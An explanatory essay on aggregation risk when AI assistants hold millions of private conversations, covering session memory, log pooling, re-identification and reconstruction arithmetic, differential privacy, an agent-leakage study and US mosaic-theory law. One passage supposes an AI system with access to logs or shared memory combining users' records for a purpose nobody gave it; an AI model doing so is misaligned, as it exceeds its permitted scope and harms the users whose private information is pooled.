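# Aggregation risk when one AI system converses with millions of people

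## One assistant, millions of separate conversations

Aggregation risk is the risk that combining information from separate conversations with an AI assistant reveals or enables something harmful that no single conversation would. An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. Courts and intelligence agencies have argued for decades over harmless facts that add up to a secret. The same concern now applies to AI assistants because a handful of companies hold a very large amount of private conversation. *Position* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, notes that people turn to assistants for matters they would rather not raise with another person, including their mental health and legal troubles.

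By its own count, OpenAI had 900 million weekly users in late February 2026, and it announced on 31 July that it had passed 1 billion active users, according to the Canadian broadcaster CTV News. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), dated 29 September, reports 1.2 billion a week. These figures count people rather than conversations, and someone who uses an assistant at work may open several in a day.

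### What a model keeps between conversations

A session is one conversation between a user and the assistant, from first message to last. The assistant's replies come from a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next. Training sets the model's weights, the many numbers that determine those predictions. Anything the model can tell a user without looking it up comes from these weights. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of Claude, describes this built-in knowledge as a by-product of the developers' effort to build a model that predicts text well.

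A reply also depends on the context, which is all the text the model can read while it writes. The context includes standing instructions from the provider (the company that runs the assistant), every message in the session so far, and any documents or search results added during it. Anthropic's *Context windows* compares the context to working memory and gives the upper limit for the company's current models as one million tokens (fragments of words), which Anthropic estimates is about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. If a session exceeds the limit, the application can have the model summarise the conversation and continue from the summary.

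The model retains nothing between replies. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a guide for developers who send text to Claude, describes the interface as stateless by default, meaning that each request must contain the whole conversation so far. If a user mentions a penicillin allergy, gets a reply, and then asks which antibiotic to take, the software sends both messages and the reply together, and the model processes them all from the beginning. If the software left out the first message, the model would have no record of the allergy. A developer can even write the assistant's earlier replies by hand, and the model will continue from them as if it had written them. Anthropic is testing an exception in which its servers store the transcript, so that developers don't have to resend it, and delete it within an hour of its last use.

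Providers run many copies of a model at once. Each running copy, or instance, serves one session or task, and all instances have the same weights. Writing a reply uses the weights without changing them, and only further training changes them, so information from one conversation does not reach the other instances. Two users who ask the same question will get similar answers because the same training lies behind both, but neither answer will draw on what the other user typed.

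The only part of a session that lasts is text that somebody has stored outside the model. A conversation log is the provider's record of the messages. A memory store holds shorter records of past sessions, which the assistant's software retrieves into the context of later ones. In Anthropic's illustration, a user states a preference on Tuesday and Claude writes a note of it. On Thursday, the software inserts the note into a new session before the user's first message, without any change to the model's weights.

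Providers can keep a complete record of a conversation even if it leaves no trace in the model, and they can keep it much longer than users expect. Mireshghallah and Li compared the providers' terms in the autumn of 2025. At that time, Anthropic kept ordinary consumer conversations for 30 days if the user had opted out of training and for five years otherwise. Google kept them for 18 months by default, and OpenAI kept chats in its "temporary" mode for up to 30 days. Providers revise these terms often, so the periods may have changed.

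### Reading separate conversations together

These separate conversations can reveal more when someone reads them together. Suppose forty residents of one town ask the assistant about stomach cramps and fever in the same week. Each gets sensible advice about fluids and when to see a doctor, and no single conversation is unusual. Someone who read all forty would suspect that the water supply was contaminated, and would also have a list of who was ill.

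Pooling means bringing information from separate sessions together so that one reader, whether a person or a machine, can combine it. Pooling is not harmful in itself. A health department would want to know about the water, while an employer or an insurer might want the list. Aggregation risk concerns the harm that pooling makes possible.

Pooling one person's sessions produces a profile of that person. A question about a lease in March, one about custody law in April and one about opening a bank account in May are each ordinary, but together they suggest that a marriage is ending. This kind of pooling requires a way to link the sessions to one person, usually an account, and companies already have commercial reasons to do it. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) describes a system that chooses advertisements based on the current conversation and, depending on the country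 and the user's settings, on context from the user's wider use of ChatGPT. OpenAI adds that users can control the personalisation and that advertisers get no access to the conversations, which means the combining takes place inside the company.

Pooling many people's sessions can reveal facts about a group, a place or an organisation without any names. The forty residents could all be anonymous, and a reader who knew roughly where they lived could still make the inference about the water. Pooling can also expose somebody who has never used an assistant. If six employees of one firm separately ask how to deal with unwanted messages from the same manager, a reader of all six sessions learns a good deal about the manager. No single employee can prevent this by being careful, because the other five sessions remain, and the manager has no account whose settings could be changed.

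Assistants designed around one user are poorly suited to cases that involve other people. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) reviewed 58 studies of such cases in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*. They find the single-user assumption even in the format in which models receive text, which usually has one role for "the user" no matter who is speaking. They count non-users among the people affected, because an assistant can receive their information through someone else's request or a microphone in a shared room. The review shows how varied the problems are but not how common, because it included only studies that established a risk. It also deals mostly with a few people around one assistant, such as a family or a team, rather than a billion users whose sessions are stored in one company's logs.

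### How information crosses, and who might combine it

Information can pass between sessions by four routes: memory, training, log analysis, and faults in shared infrastructure. Memory adds notes from earlier sessions to the context of later ones, and it normally connects the sessions of a single account.

Providers train a model by adjusting its weights on transcripts of past sessions and installing the result in every instance, so something one user typed could in principle surface in a reply to another. When Mireshghallah and Li made their comparison, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI (which makes the assistant Grok) all trained on consumers' conversations by default. At OpenAI and Anthropic, even a user who had opted out could release a conversation for training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down on a reply. In Northeastern University's *The five crucial ways LLMs can endanger your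 privacy*, Li explains that it is extremely difficult to establish what a model has memorised, and that people who want it deleted do not know how to erase it.

In log analysis, the provider runs software, now often another language model, over stored transcripts and reads the output. The analysis can draw on the full text of every session the provider has kept, and it does not depend on the assistant's memory or on retraining it. Software faults can also expose text by accident. The same machines and databases serve many users at once, so an error can deliver one user's text to another. A flaw in Meta's assistant that came to light in July 2025 let users see other people's private prompts and the replies to them.

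The provider, a government, an intruder, or the AI system itself might pool these conversations. The provider is in the best position to do so, since it already has the logs, the memory stores and the weights, and it writes the terms of service that largely determine what it may do with them.

A government can demand the records a provider holds. Mireshghallah and Li point out that conversations with an assistant lack the legal protection given to what clients tell lawyers or patients tell doctors, so they can be subpoenaed. Courts can also order a provider to keep records it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing the *New York Times*'s lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve consumers' chats, including those users had deleted. The order arose from a private dispute and concerned preservation, not surveillance, but it applied to a vast number of people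 who had no part in the case.

An intruder needs no legal power to obtain conversations that somebody else has already collected. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had left a database open to the internet, with over a million lines of logs that included chat histories. A month later, a breach of OmniGPT, a smaller service, exposed more than 34 million messages from about 30,000 accounts. Mireshghallah and Li cite both cases as evidence that central storage is prone to this kind of loss. Neither case shows that anybody went on to combine the conversations, which outsiders would seldom be able to observe.

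The AI system itself is the least familiar candidate. An instance serving one ordinary session cannot pool anything, because it has only the weights and its own context. It could do so if the provider gave it access to more, for example by assigning it to analyse logs or by letting many instances write to a shared memory store. When the model combines records on the provider's instructions, the provider is doing the pooling, with the model as its tool. But a model with such access might also combine records for a purpose nobody had given it. That risk depends on how the model behaves, which ordinary data protection does little to address because it regulates what companies and officials do.

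### What privacy researchers have studied

Most research on privacy in AI has focused on problems other than aggregation. Mireshghallah and Li identified 1,322 papers on the privacy of modern AI systems from eight leading conferences in machine learning, language processing and computer security between 2016 and 2025. They used the language model GPT-4.1 to sort the papers by the kind of incident each one could help to detect or prevent.

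| Kind of incident | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A model reproduces its training data | 48.4% |
| Chats leak through the provider, by a breach or by consent that users did not understand | 43.6% |
| A model infers personal attributes from innocuous text or images | 5.8% |
| An assistant or agent leaks chats or documents in the course of its work | 2.0% |
| A model gathers scattered public facts about a person | 0.2% |

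The top two rows make up the 92% of papers that Mireshghallah and Li regard as a misallocation of effort. The imbalance was greatest at the machine-learning conferences, where only 4.4% of papers fell into the other three rows, compared with 13.4% in security and 20% in language processing. The last row, which they call direct attribute aggregation, contains about three papers from ten years. Li told Northeastern University that it is potentially the most dangerous of the five because it takes no technical skill.

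These figures support the view that aggregation has been little studied, but less directly than they seem to, because "aggregation" in the table means searching the public web for facts about one individual. In the paper's example, a query turned up the name of somebody's cat, a common answer to password-recovery questions. The table has no separate row for pooling many users' private sessions. The second row does include some relevant work on methods for training or running a model without collecting users' raw text in one place, and a provider that never collects the text cannot pool it. But Mireshghallah and Li argue that these methods reduce performance and convenience, sometimes prohibitively, and that central collection is likely to remain the norm. If so, the neglected question is what the collected conversations reveal in combination.

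The count itself has a smaller problem. The sorting matched the authors' own judgement on 96% of a sample of fifty papers, which is reassuring about the large categories. But the smallest category has only 0.2% of the papers, so a sample of fifty would contain an average of 0.1 papers from it, and its share could easily be off by a factor of two or more. Even several times that share would be very small. The choice of conferences probably matters more, because it leaves out law and official statistics, two fields that were dealing with the combination of harmless records long before chatbots existed.

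## Why combined facts reveal more than separate ones

Combining records can add information in four ways. A reader can narrow a population down to one person, join two records through something they share, average many records until a faint trend stands out, or reconstruct individual records from totals. The number of conversations needed ranges from as few as two for a join to possibly several hundred thousand for an average.

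### Narrowing

A fact about an unknown person rules out everyone it does not fit. If it fits a fraction p of the population, learning it provides −log₂ p bits of information, and each bit halves the number of people who remain. The world has about 8.2 billion people, or roughly 2³³, so about 33 bits can single out one of them. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, gives an example using 2007 population figures. A birthday provides 8.5 bits, and living in ZIP code 40203 in Louisville, Kentucky, which had 452 residents, provides 23.8. The total of 32.3 bits is just short of the 32.6 needed at the time, and the person's gender adds one more.

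Bits of identifying information from separate facts add up because the fractions of people who match each fact multiply. Suppose someone in a city of one million mentions, in three separate sessions, being a nurse, having a certain chronic illness and working nights. If 1 resident in 50 is a nurse, 20,000 people remain. If 1 in 100 of them has the illness, 200 remain, and if 1 in 40 of those works nights, 5 remain.

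That multiplication is valid only for independent facts, and nurses work nights far more often than other people do. If one nurse in four works nights, the third fact leaves 50 people instead of 5 and provides 2 bits of information instead of 5.3. EFF gives an extreme example: a star sign provides 3.6 bits on its own, but none to someone who already knows the birthday. Correlation can also help the person searching, because a fact that is rarer among nurses than in the whole city narrows the group more than it would if the facts were independent.

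A short list of candidates does not yet identify one person. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) calculate the chance that nobody else among n people fits a description as (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, where p is the description's frequency. If the facts about the nurse were independent, p would be 1 in 200,000 and the chance that nobody else fits would be below 1%. One more independent fact, true of 1 person in 100, would raise that chance to 95%.

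In 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney identified the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, from his postal code, birth date and gender. A model that allows for correlations between attributes gives her match a 77% chance of having been right. If the records had also included his number of children, which was five, the chance would have been 99.8%. The model also estimates that 15 demographic attributes are enough to make 99.98% of people in Massachusetts unique.

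Modern records hold many more than 15 facts about a person. *Robust de-anonymization of large sparse datasets* (Narayanan and Shmatikov, 2019) points out that a history of films watched or places visited can contain hundreds of observations per person, so blurring a few of them does little to prevent identification. The same is true of a long chat history.

But the larger the crowd, the more people resemble the target by chance. In an example from *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025), a technique that correctly identifies 99% of people in a group of 100 and 80% in a group of 1,000 would identify only about 21% in a group of 10,000. The paper also shows that the 33-bit rule is misleading because it assumes that all descriptions are equally common. With an average of 40 bits, more than the rule requires, the share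 of the world's population that a technique could correctly identify falls from 99% to 45% as the distribution of descriptions becomes more uneven.

Accuracy also depends heavily on the task. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) reports that language models found 45.1% of the true matches between Hacker News forum accounts and LinkedIn profiles, with 99% of the proposed matches correct, but only 2.8% in a harder test on Reddit. Certainty is seldom possible. Hayes (2014), in *Uniquely Me!*, relays the objection that nobody can prove a combination of attributes is unique without a complete register of the population.

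### Joining

In one session, a laboratory technician asks an assistant to tidy a table that lists sample 7731 as positive for HIV. In another, a clinic receptionist asks for help with a letter to Maria Ortiz about sample 7731. Neither session alone links Ortiz to the diagnosis, but anyone who reads both can match the sample number and learn that she has HIV.

Database programmers call this operation a join and the shared item a key. If one record links a key to A and another links the same key to B, the join links A to B. The join requires no statistics, and the rest of the population doesn't matter as long as the key belongs to only one person.

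Several ordinary facts can together serve as a key if they narrow the population enough, as Sweeney's three did. According to Narayanan and Shmatikov, companies that trade personal data mostly don't need to combine facts this way, because their records already carry supposedly anonymous identifiers, such as scrambled phone numbers or email addresses. Two companies that scramble the same address in the same way get the same result, so they can match their records on it. A user's account with an AI assistant is also a key, because the assistant's memory can use it to join facts from sessions months apart.

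Joining facts from different sessions produces false matches when the key that links them is less distinctive than it looks. For example, two laboratories may each have a sample numbered 7731. A million sessions contain about 500 billion pairs, so even a very small rate of accidental matches would produce many of them.

Combined facts can also be out of date. If each fact in a profile has a 90% chance of still being true, and the facts change independently, a profile of five facts is entirely correct only 59% of the time. People also ask questions on behalf of relatives, for fiction they are writing or out of curiosity, so a question about HIV is poor evidence that the person asking has it.

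### Averaging

Averaging can reveal something about a population that none of its members knows. Suppose 1 user in 1,000 raises some topic in a normal week, and one week the share rises by 20%, to 1.2 in 1,000. Among 1,000 users, the expected number rises from 1 to 1.2, but chance alone often moves the count anywhere between 0 and 3, so the rise can't be detected.

With n users and a normal share of p, the expected count is np. If users act independently, the standard deviation of the count (the typical size of its chance variation) is √(np(1 − p)), which is almost exactly √(np) when p is small. The rise adds 0.2np to the count. Measured in standard deviations, it is therefore

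0.2np ÷ √(np) = 0.2√(np).

For the rise to be three standard deviations above normal, √(np) must be 15, so np must be 225. Since p is 1 in 1,000, n is 225,000. Among that many users, about 225 raise the topic in a normal week, give or take 15, and about 270 raise it in the unusual week.

More generally, a proportional rise of r reaches z standard deviations when n = z²/(pr²), so a rise half as large requires four times as many users. With a billion users, a rise of 0.3% in the same topic would reach three standard deviations. This assumes that the analyst knows the normal share exactly, from a long history. With only one earlier week for comparison, both counts would vary by chance, and the analyst would need about 495,000 users instead of 225,000.

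The same sensitivity produces false alarms. When nothing has changed, about one count in 740 will still be at least three standard deviations too high. A provider that tracked 10,000 topics in 50 regions would make 500,000 comparisons a week and could expect about 675 false alarms. Raising the threshold to five standard deviations would cut these to about one every seven weeks, but a region would then need 625,000 users instead of 225,000 for the 20% rise to reach the threshold.

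A higher threshold does not help when users influence one another or react to the same event. After a television drama about a rare disease, thousands of healthy people may ask about its symptoms, and an analyst could mistake this real rise in questions for an outbreak.

### Reconstruction

Totals and averages mention nobody, but they can reveal facts about a person when combined with something someone already knows. *Understanding Database Reconstruction Attacks on Public Data* (Garfinkel, Abowd and Martindale, 2019) gives a simple example. If a statistical agency reports that a block has two residents with an average age of 35, either resident can work out the other's age. A resident aged 30 knows that the ages add up to 70, so the neighbour is 40.

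Outsiders can also work out facts about individuals if they have enough totals. Suppose a provider publishes how many users in various groups have asked about bankruptcy, but never reports on a single person. The count is 1 for Ana and Ben, 1 for Ben and Carla, and 2 for Ana and Carla, so Ana and Carla must both have asked and Ben cannot have.

In 2003, the computer scientists Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved that rounding totals or adding a little random error often fails to protect the individual values behind them. *The Theory of Reconstruction Attacks* (Cohen, Nikolov and colleagues, 2020) sets out the argument for n people who each have a secret value of 0 or 1. An attacker who can tell the people apart by other information gets a count of the 1s in every possible group, with each count wrong by at most αn. Any set of guesses consistent with all the counts is then wrong for at most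 4αn people. Counts with errors of up to 5% of the population therefore expose at least 80% of the secrets.

To prove this, suppose a consistent set of guesses is wrong about more than 4αn people. Then it has either more than 2αn false 0s or more than 2αn false 1s. For the group of people with that kind of error, the true count and the guessed count differ by more than 2αn. But both counts must lie within αn of the published count, so they can differ by at most 2αn, which is a contradiction.

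That attack is impractical, because even 100 people form about 10³⁰ possible groups. Dinur and Nissim's second result needs only a number of randomly chosen groups proportional to n, and a computer can find the solution efficiently, but the counts must be more accurate, with errors well below √n. For a million people, that means errors well under 1,000, or 0.1% of the population. Larger errors stop this attack but don't guarantee privacy. For instance, if an agency computed its statistics from a random half of the records, nobody could reconstruct the other half, but the people in the sample could be fully exposed.

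In *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023) reconstructed individual records on a national scale from published tables. Each published count is an equation that the unknown records must satisfy, and they used standard optimisation software to find records that satisfied all the equations. A block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident, so the tables can be combined without software. One table gives the resident's race, another the sex and age group, and a third the ethnicity, and together they describe a non-Hispanic white man aged 25 to 29. The tables for a block of 16 people in Alabama also allow only one set of records.

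Abowd and colleagues used 34 of the census's 180 sets of tables. In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, exactly one set of records fitted the tables for sex, age group, race and ethnicity. Without two of the 34 sets, both about race, the number would have been 83 million people, so publishing those two exposed another 14 million.

In *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, Muralidhar (2022) objected to earlier Census Bureau results, arguing that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the tables and that each would attach different identities to the records. Abowd and colleagues responded by calculating how much any two solutions could differ. In the 70% of blocks that were solved exactly, they cannot differ at all, so the objection fails there. Nationwide they can differ in at most 20.1% of records, so the objection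 still partly holds in other blocks. The Bureau had also swapped some households between areas before making the tables, so an exact reconstruction recovers the swapped records and not always the original answers. Even so, in the exactly solved blocks an attacker could infer race and ethnicity with 95% accuracy for 3.4 million people who differed from the most common type of resident in their block.

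### Why checking each query fails

Database researchers were studying these problems by the 1970s. They used "inference problem" for the deduction of a restricted fact from permitted ones, and "aggregation" for collections that are more sensitive than any item in them. One early defence was to refuse any query that covered too few people. In 1979, Dorothy Denning, Peter Denning and Mayer Schwartz analysed the tracker, a method of getting around this defence by combining the answers to permitted queries to work out a forbidden one.

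Suppose a company with 800 employees lets managers query its assistant's logs, as long as each query covers at least 100 people. A manager asks how many employees have sought advice on personal debt, and the answer is 31. The manager then asks the same question about all employees except the finance director, and the answer is 30. Each query covers far more than 100 people, but together they reveal that the finance director has sought advice on personal debt.

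Checking each query against earlier ones would catch this pair, but two managers could avoid the check by asking one question each. The check would also miss anything a manager had learned elsewhere. Even a refusal can reveal that the director has sought advice, if the system refuses only in that case.

AI agents that search the web present a similar problem. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) presents 1,001 research tasks, most of which require an agent to move back and forth between a company's private documents and the public web. A second language model plays an observer who sees only the web searches, in order. In one example, the agent searches twice for how much online traffic grew in 2020 at a company called Lee's Market. It then finds the answer, 15%, in a private document and searches the web for something else involving 15% for the next step of the task. The observer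 infers that the company's traffic grew by 15%, although no search contains that statement.

Gurung and colleagues tested whether the observer could guess the research question, answer specific questions about the private documents, or state private facts without prompting. Their main measure is the share of tasks in which the observer got at least one private answer or fact fully or partly right. This share ranged from 9.7% to 42.9% across six openly available models. Instructing the agent to avoid leaks cut the rate from 9.7% to 1.9% for one model and made no difference for another.

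Training had larger effects. When Gurung and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, only to succeed at the tasks, its leakage rose from 34.0% to 51.8%. When they added a penalty for leaks, leakage fell to 6.5%, and the model still completed 58.1% of tasks, up from 48.7% before training. The penalty applied both to what each batch of searches revealed by itself and to what it added to earlier batches. Penalizing only the first resulted in 15.1% leakage, and penalizing only the second resulted in 14.5%. The model trained with both parts of the penalty searched more often than the original, but it named the company, the key an observer needs for a join, in 16.8% of searches instead of 42.9%.

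These rates come from a stress test. Gurung and colleagues discarded questions that an agent could easily research without typing the private fact, and their observer saw every search for one task, with no one else's searches mixed in. The rates also include leaks from a single careless search, so they do not measure how much combining searches contributes on its own. Comparing the penalties gives better evidence of that.

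### A limit on what releases can reveal together

In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork observes that publishing statistics can threaten privacy even if an organisation fully controls who has access to its data, where the data goes and what people use it for. Differential privacy, which Dwork and others introduced in 2006, addresses this by limiting how much any one record can affect the published statistics.

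Let M be a procedure that turns a dataset into a published result with the help of some randomness, and let x and x′ be any two datasets that differ by one record. In the form that Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *URANIA*, apply to summaries of chatbot conversations, M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set E of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ.

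Here e is about 2.718, ε sets the strength of the guarantee (smaller is stronger), and δ is a small allowance for failure. The examples below use the simplest version, in which δ is zero. If ε is 0.1, including a person's record makes any result at most 1.105 times as likely as it would be without it. An organisation can achieve this for a count by adding random noise with a typical size of 1/ε, or about 10.

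The guarantee holds whatever else the attacker knows, and it weakens predictably as releases accumulate. If an organisation publishes k results from the same data, each with a guarantee of ε, the total privacy loss is at most kε. This property, called composition, follows from the definition because each release multiplies the odds by at most e^ε, so k releases multiply them by at most e^(kε). The manager's two queries about debt would have a combined privacy loss of up to 2ε, however innocent each one looked.

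Small privacy losses add up quickly. A weekly report with an ε of 0.1 has a total ε of up to 5.2 after a year, which raises the limit on the odds from 1.105 to about 181. Narayanan and Shmatikov cite research that found Apple's version of differential privacy used an ε of 16 per day, when experts typically consider about 1 acceptable. At 16, the limit is nearly 9 million, which offers little protection.

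The same arithmetic applies to groups of records. If two datasets differ by k records, changing one record at a time turns the first into the second in k steps. Each step changes the odds by a factor of at most e^ε, so the guarantee for the group is kε. In URANIA a record is one conversation, so a user with 200 conversations gets a guarantee 200 times weaker than a user with one.

Suppose 500 employees of a company each have one session about an unannounced merger. With ε at 0.1, each employee's own session has strong protection. But all 500 sessions share the secret of the merger, so the ε for that secret is 500 × 0.1 = 50. The odds can then shift by a factor of up to e⁵⁰, about 5 followed by 21 zeros, which rules out practically nothing. A published count of sessions that mention the two companies together would rise from roughly 0 to roughly 500, and noise of about 10 would hide any one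 employee's session but not the merger.

Differential privacy permits this because it is designed to protect individuals while letting analysts learn about populations. A provider could protect the merger as strongly as it now protects one employee by reducing ε to 0.0002, but that would add noise of about 5,000 to every count. Noise that large would also hide forty people in one town with stomach cramps and fever.

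## Mosaic theory and the law of combined information

Mosaic theory is the claim that facts that are harmless on their own can reveal something sensitive when combined. In American law, government agencies rely on it to withhold documents, while people under surveillance rely on it to stop the government from gathering facts about them. Securities lawyers use the same name for a rule that lets an analyst combine small facts about a company and trade on the result. Judges developed most of this law before AI assistants existed, but have now begun to decide who may read chat logs.

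Jaffer (2010) writes in *The Mosaic Theory* that the theory is uncontroversial as a statement about the world, and the arithmetic of narrowing and joining supports that view. But Jaffer adds that lawyers usually offer it as an argument. A judge then has to know whether a particular document or set of records would complete a picture, which depends on what else the reader has.

### Withholding harmless facts

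A federal appeals court made an early version of the argument in *United States v. Marchetti* (1972). It required Victor Marchetti, a former CIA officer, to submit his writing about the agency for review before publishing it. The judges reasoned that a fact that looks trivial to an outsider may matter greatly to someone who knows the context, and that courts seldom know that context.

In *Halkin v. Helms* (1978), opponents of the Vietnam War sued intelligence officials for intercepting their overseas messages. The government refused even to confirm whether it had intercepted any particular person's messages. The appeals court in Washington accepted the refusal, comparing intelligence work to building a mosaic from thousands of innocuous pieces. Without confirmation, the plaintiffs could not prove the interception, so their claims over it failed.

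The Supreme Court adopted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985). The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request federal agencies' records, and the requesters had used it to seek the names of researchers and universities involved in MKULTRA, a CIA programme of experiments on controlling human behaviour. The Court let the agency withhold the universities' names as well as the researchers', because a foreign intelligence service could combine a seemingly harmless detail, such as a university's name, with other facts to identify the researcher.

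Courts have serious reasons to defer to agencies on such questions. An intelligence officer may know which other facts a foreign service has, and often cannot explain the danger in open court without revealing the missing information. A court can also release a wrongly withheld document later, but it cannot take back one that an adversary has read. WNYC Studios' *Sum of Its Parts* adds that American agencies work out other countries' plans from scraps of public information, so officials have good reason to expect other countries to do the same.

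The mosaic theory could justify withholding almost anything. In *The Mosaic Theory, National Security, and the Freedom of Information Act*, Pozen (2005) traces how agencies began to assert the theory more aggressively after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pozen considers it "essentially valid" but argues that agencies and courts have applied it in ways that nobody can falsify. A requester cannot show that a fact is harmless without knowing the other pieces. If an earlier release of similar facts did no damage, the agency can answer that the adversary has not yet found the rest.

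Pozen therefore argues, against precedent, that judges should scrutinize mosaic claims more closely. The Act supports this, since it puts the burden of justifying secrecy on the agency and requires courts to consider the matter afresh. A judge could ask the agency to explain in private which pieces of information it has in mind and what someone could infer from them. The agency would then have to make a specific claim rather than rely on the general truth that harmless pieces can be revealing when combined, though some uncertainty would remain.

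An agency could also test such claims by experiment. In 1982, William Webster, then director of the FBI, published an article about mosaic theory that described a test called "Operation Mosaic". Judge Williams, recounting the article in a later appeals-court opinion, explains that Webster was concerned with seemingly innocuous information released under the Act. An agency could give analysts only released documents and public sources, and record what they worked out. Such a test would have limits, because the agency would still have to guess what a foreign service already knew. Outsiders would also need to check the test, since the agency would have an interest in the result.

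### Classifying a compilation

US officials can also classify a compilation of items that are individually unclassified. Executive Order 13526, which President Barack Obama signed in 2009, sets out rules for classifying government information, and Section 1.7(e) allows this only if the compilation reveals an additional association or relationship. That relationship must meet the order's ordinary standards for classification, and the individual items must not already reveal it.

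Under the ordinary standards, the information must belong to a listed category, such as military plans, and the government must own, produce or control it. An authorised official must also be able to identify or describe the damage to national security that disclosure could reasonably cause.

Suppose a navy publishes a fuel contract, a port closes a berth for a week, and a clinic orders malaria tablets. A file showing that all three facts concern the same ship may reveal a deployment, so officials could classify it. They could not classify a file of 300 unrelated contracts merely because it was long.

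These conditions require more than the argument that succeeded in *Sims*, because an official must identify the relationship the compilation reveals. But the classification protects only the compilation. The contract, the closure and the order remain unclassified, so anyone who collects them again can reach the same conclusion.

That is a weakness when officials use a commercial AI assistant. Three officials could each ask about a different one of the three facts without discussing anything classified, and the provider's logs would contain all three. It is unclear whether the order would cover this accidental compilation, because officials would have to know it existed and show that the government owned, produced or controlled the information.

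### Adding up surveillance

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches. Police generally need a warrant to search for evidence of a crime, and a judge may issue one only if there is probable cause and the warrant describes what the police will search. These requirements apply only if an investigative method counts as a search. Since *Katz v. United States* (1967), the main test for a search has been whether the police intruded on an expectation of privacy that society accepts as reasonable.

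Two lines of cases made it difficult to object to combining records. In *United States v. Knotts* (1983), the Supreme Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a radio beeper to follow a car on public roads, because anybody could have seen the car. Under the third-party doctrine, which the Court developed in cases about bank records and dialled telephone numbers, people lose protection for information they voluntarily give to a business. If no single sighting or record is protected, a collection of them would seem to be unprotected too.

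The appeals court in Washington rejected that conclusion in *United States v. Maynard* (2010). Police had used GPS to track the car of a suspected drug dealer, Antoine Jones, for four weeks. The court held that a month of movements reveals habits, omissions and combinations that a single trip does not. One visit to a gynaecologist reveals little about a woman, but a visit to a baby-supply shop a few weeks later suggests that she is pregnant.

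The judges borrowed this argument from the government. *Why DOJ Withheld the Correlations Opinion*, by emptywheel, reproduces a passage that quotes *Sims* and compares the court's reasoning to the mosaic theory that agencies invoke in national security cases. The argument was easier to test in Jones's case than in a secrecy case, where it isn't known who holds the other pieces. The police had all the pieces, and prosecutors had used them to link Jones to a house where his associates kept cocaine.

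The objection to *Maynard* was that it set no clear limit. In *Applying the Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment*, Kerr (2011) asked how much surveillance amounted to a search. Kerr (2012) points out in *The Mosaic Theory of the Fourth Amendment* that courts before *Maynard* had assessed each step of an investigation separately. He urged them to keep doing so, because a court that adds steps together must decide which ones to include and over what period.

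The Supreme Court reviewed the case as *United States v. Jones* (2012) and decided it on the narrower ground that police had trespassed by attaching the device to the car. But five justices, in separate opinions, accepted that long-term tracking could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), a majority applied that view to records of which cell towers a suspect's phone had connected to. It held that obtaining seven days of these records was a search and left open whether obtaining records for a shorter period would be.

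*The Mosaic Theory's Two Steps*, a survey of lower court decisions after *Carpenter*, finds that many courts avoided counting days of data by looking at the nature of the information instead of the amount. This lets a court set a rule for a whole type of data, so police can know the rule before they ask for the data.

### Two hours of location data

The Supreme Court answered the question about shorter periods on 29 June 2026, in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). A man had robbed a credit union in Virginia in May 2019, and police had no suspect. They obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to identify the phones inside a given area at a given time. Google then stored a record called Location History for more than 500 million users who had turned it on. Location History recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within about 20 metres.

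Google first gave police anonymised data for 19 users who had been within 150 metres of the credit union during one hour. Police then chose nine, and Google supplied two hours of their movements, including movements outside the area. Finally, police asked for the names of three, one of whom was Okello Chatrie. A judge gave approval at the start but not at the later stages.

If protection depends on how much data the police collect, small collections have none. The appeals court's panel had used this mosaic reasoning against Chatrie. In the passage that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, the panel cited *Maynard* and reasoned that two hours of data showed only an individual trip and revealed too little about his life for collecting it to count as a search.

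Six of the nine justices disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for five of them, held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone's location records, even when the records cover only two hours and a technology company holds them. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed that there had been a search, but because he considered the records Chatrie's property. Justices Samuel Alito, Clarence Thomas and Amy Coney Barrett dissented.

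Kagan gave several reasons for protecting short periods. Two hours of data can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist or an abortion clinic, and police can choose after the event which two hours to examine. Kagan also noted that the Fourth Amendment has never depended on how much a search finds, and that the recordings in *Katz* lasted only 18 minutes. A time limit would also invite evasion, since police who could take six hours of data without a warrant might ask for another six soon afterwards.

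The Court sent the question of whether the warrant was valid back to the appeals court. According to the UNC School of Government's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026), Chatrie's conviction will almost certainly survive despite the ruling, because courts generally admit evidence that police gathered in good faith under a warrant.

### Whether courts still need a mosaic theory

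If even two hours of data are protected, courts no longer need to ask how many hours amount to a search. *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, by the law firm Stevens & Lee, suggests that the decision may therefore end mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law in practice. This seems right for phone location records that police demand from a company. Even Kerr (2026), in a brief arguing that Chatrie probably had no Fourth Amendment claim, urged the Court not to rely on the short duration of the data.

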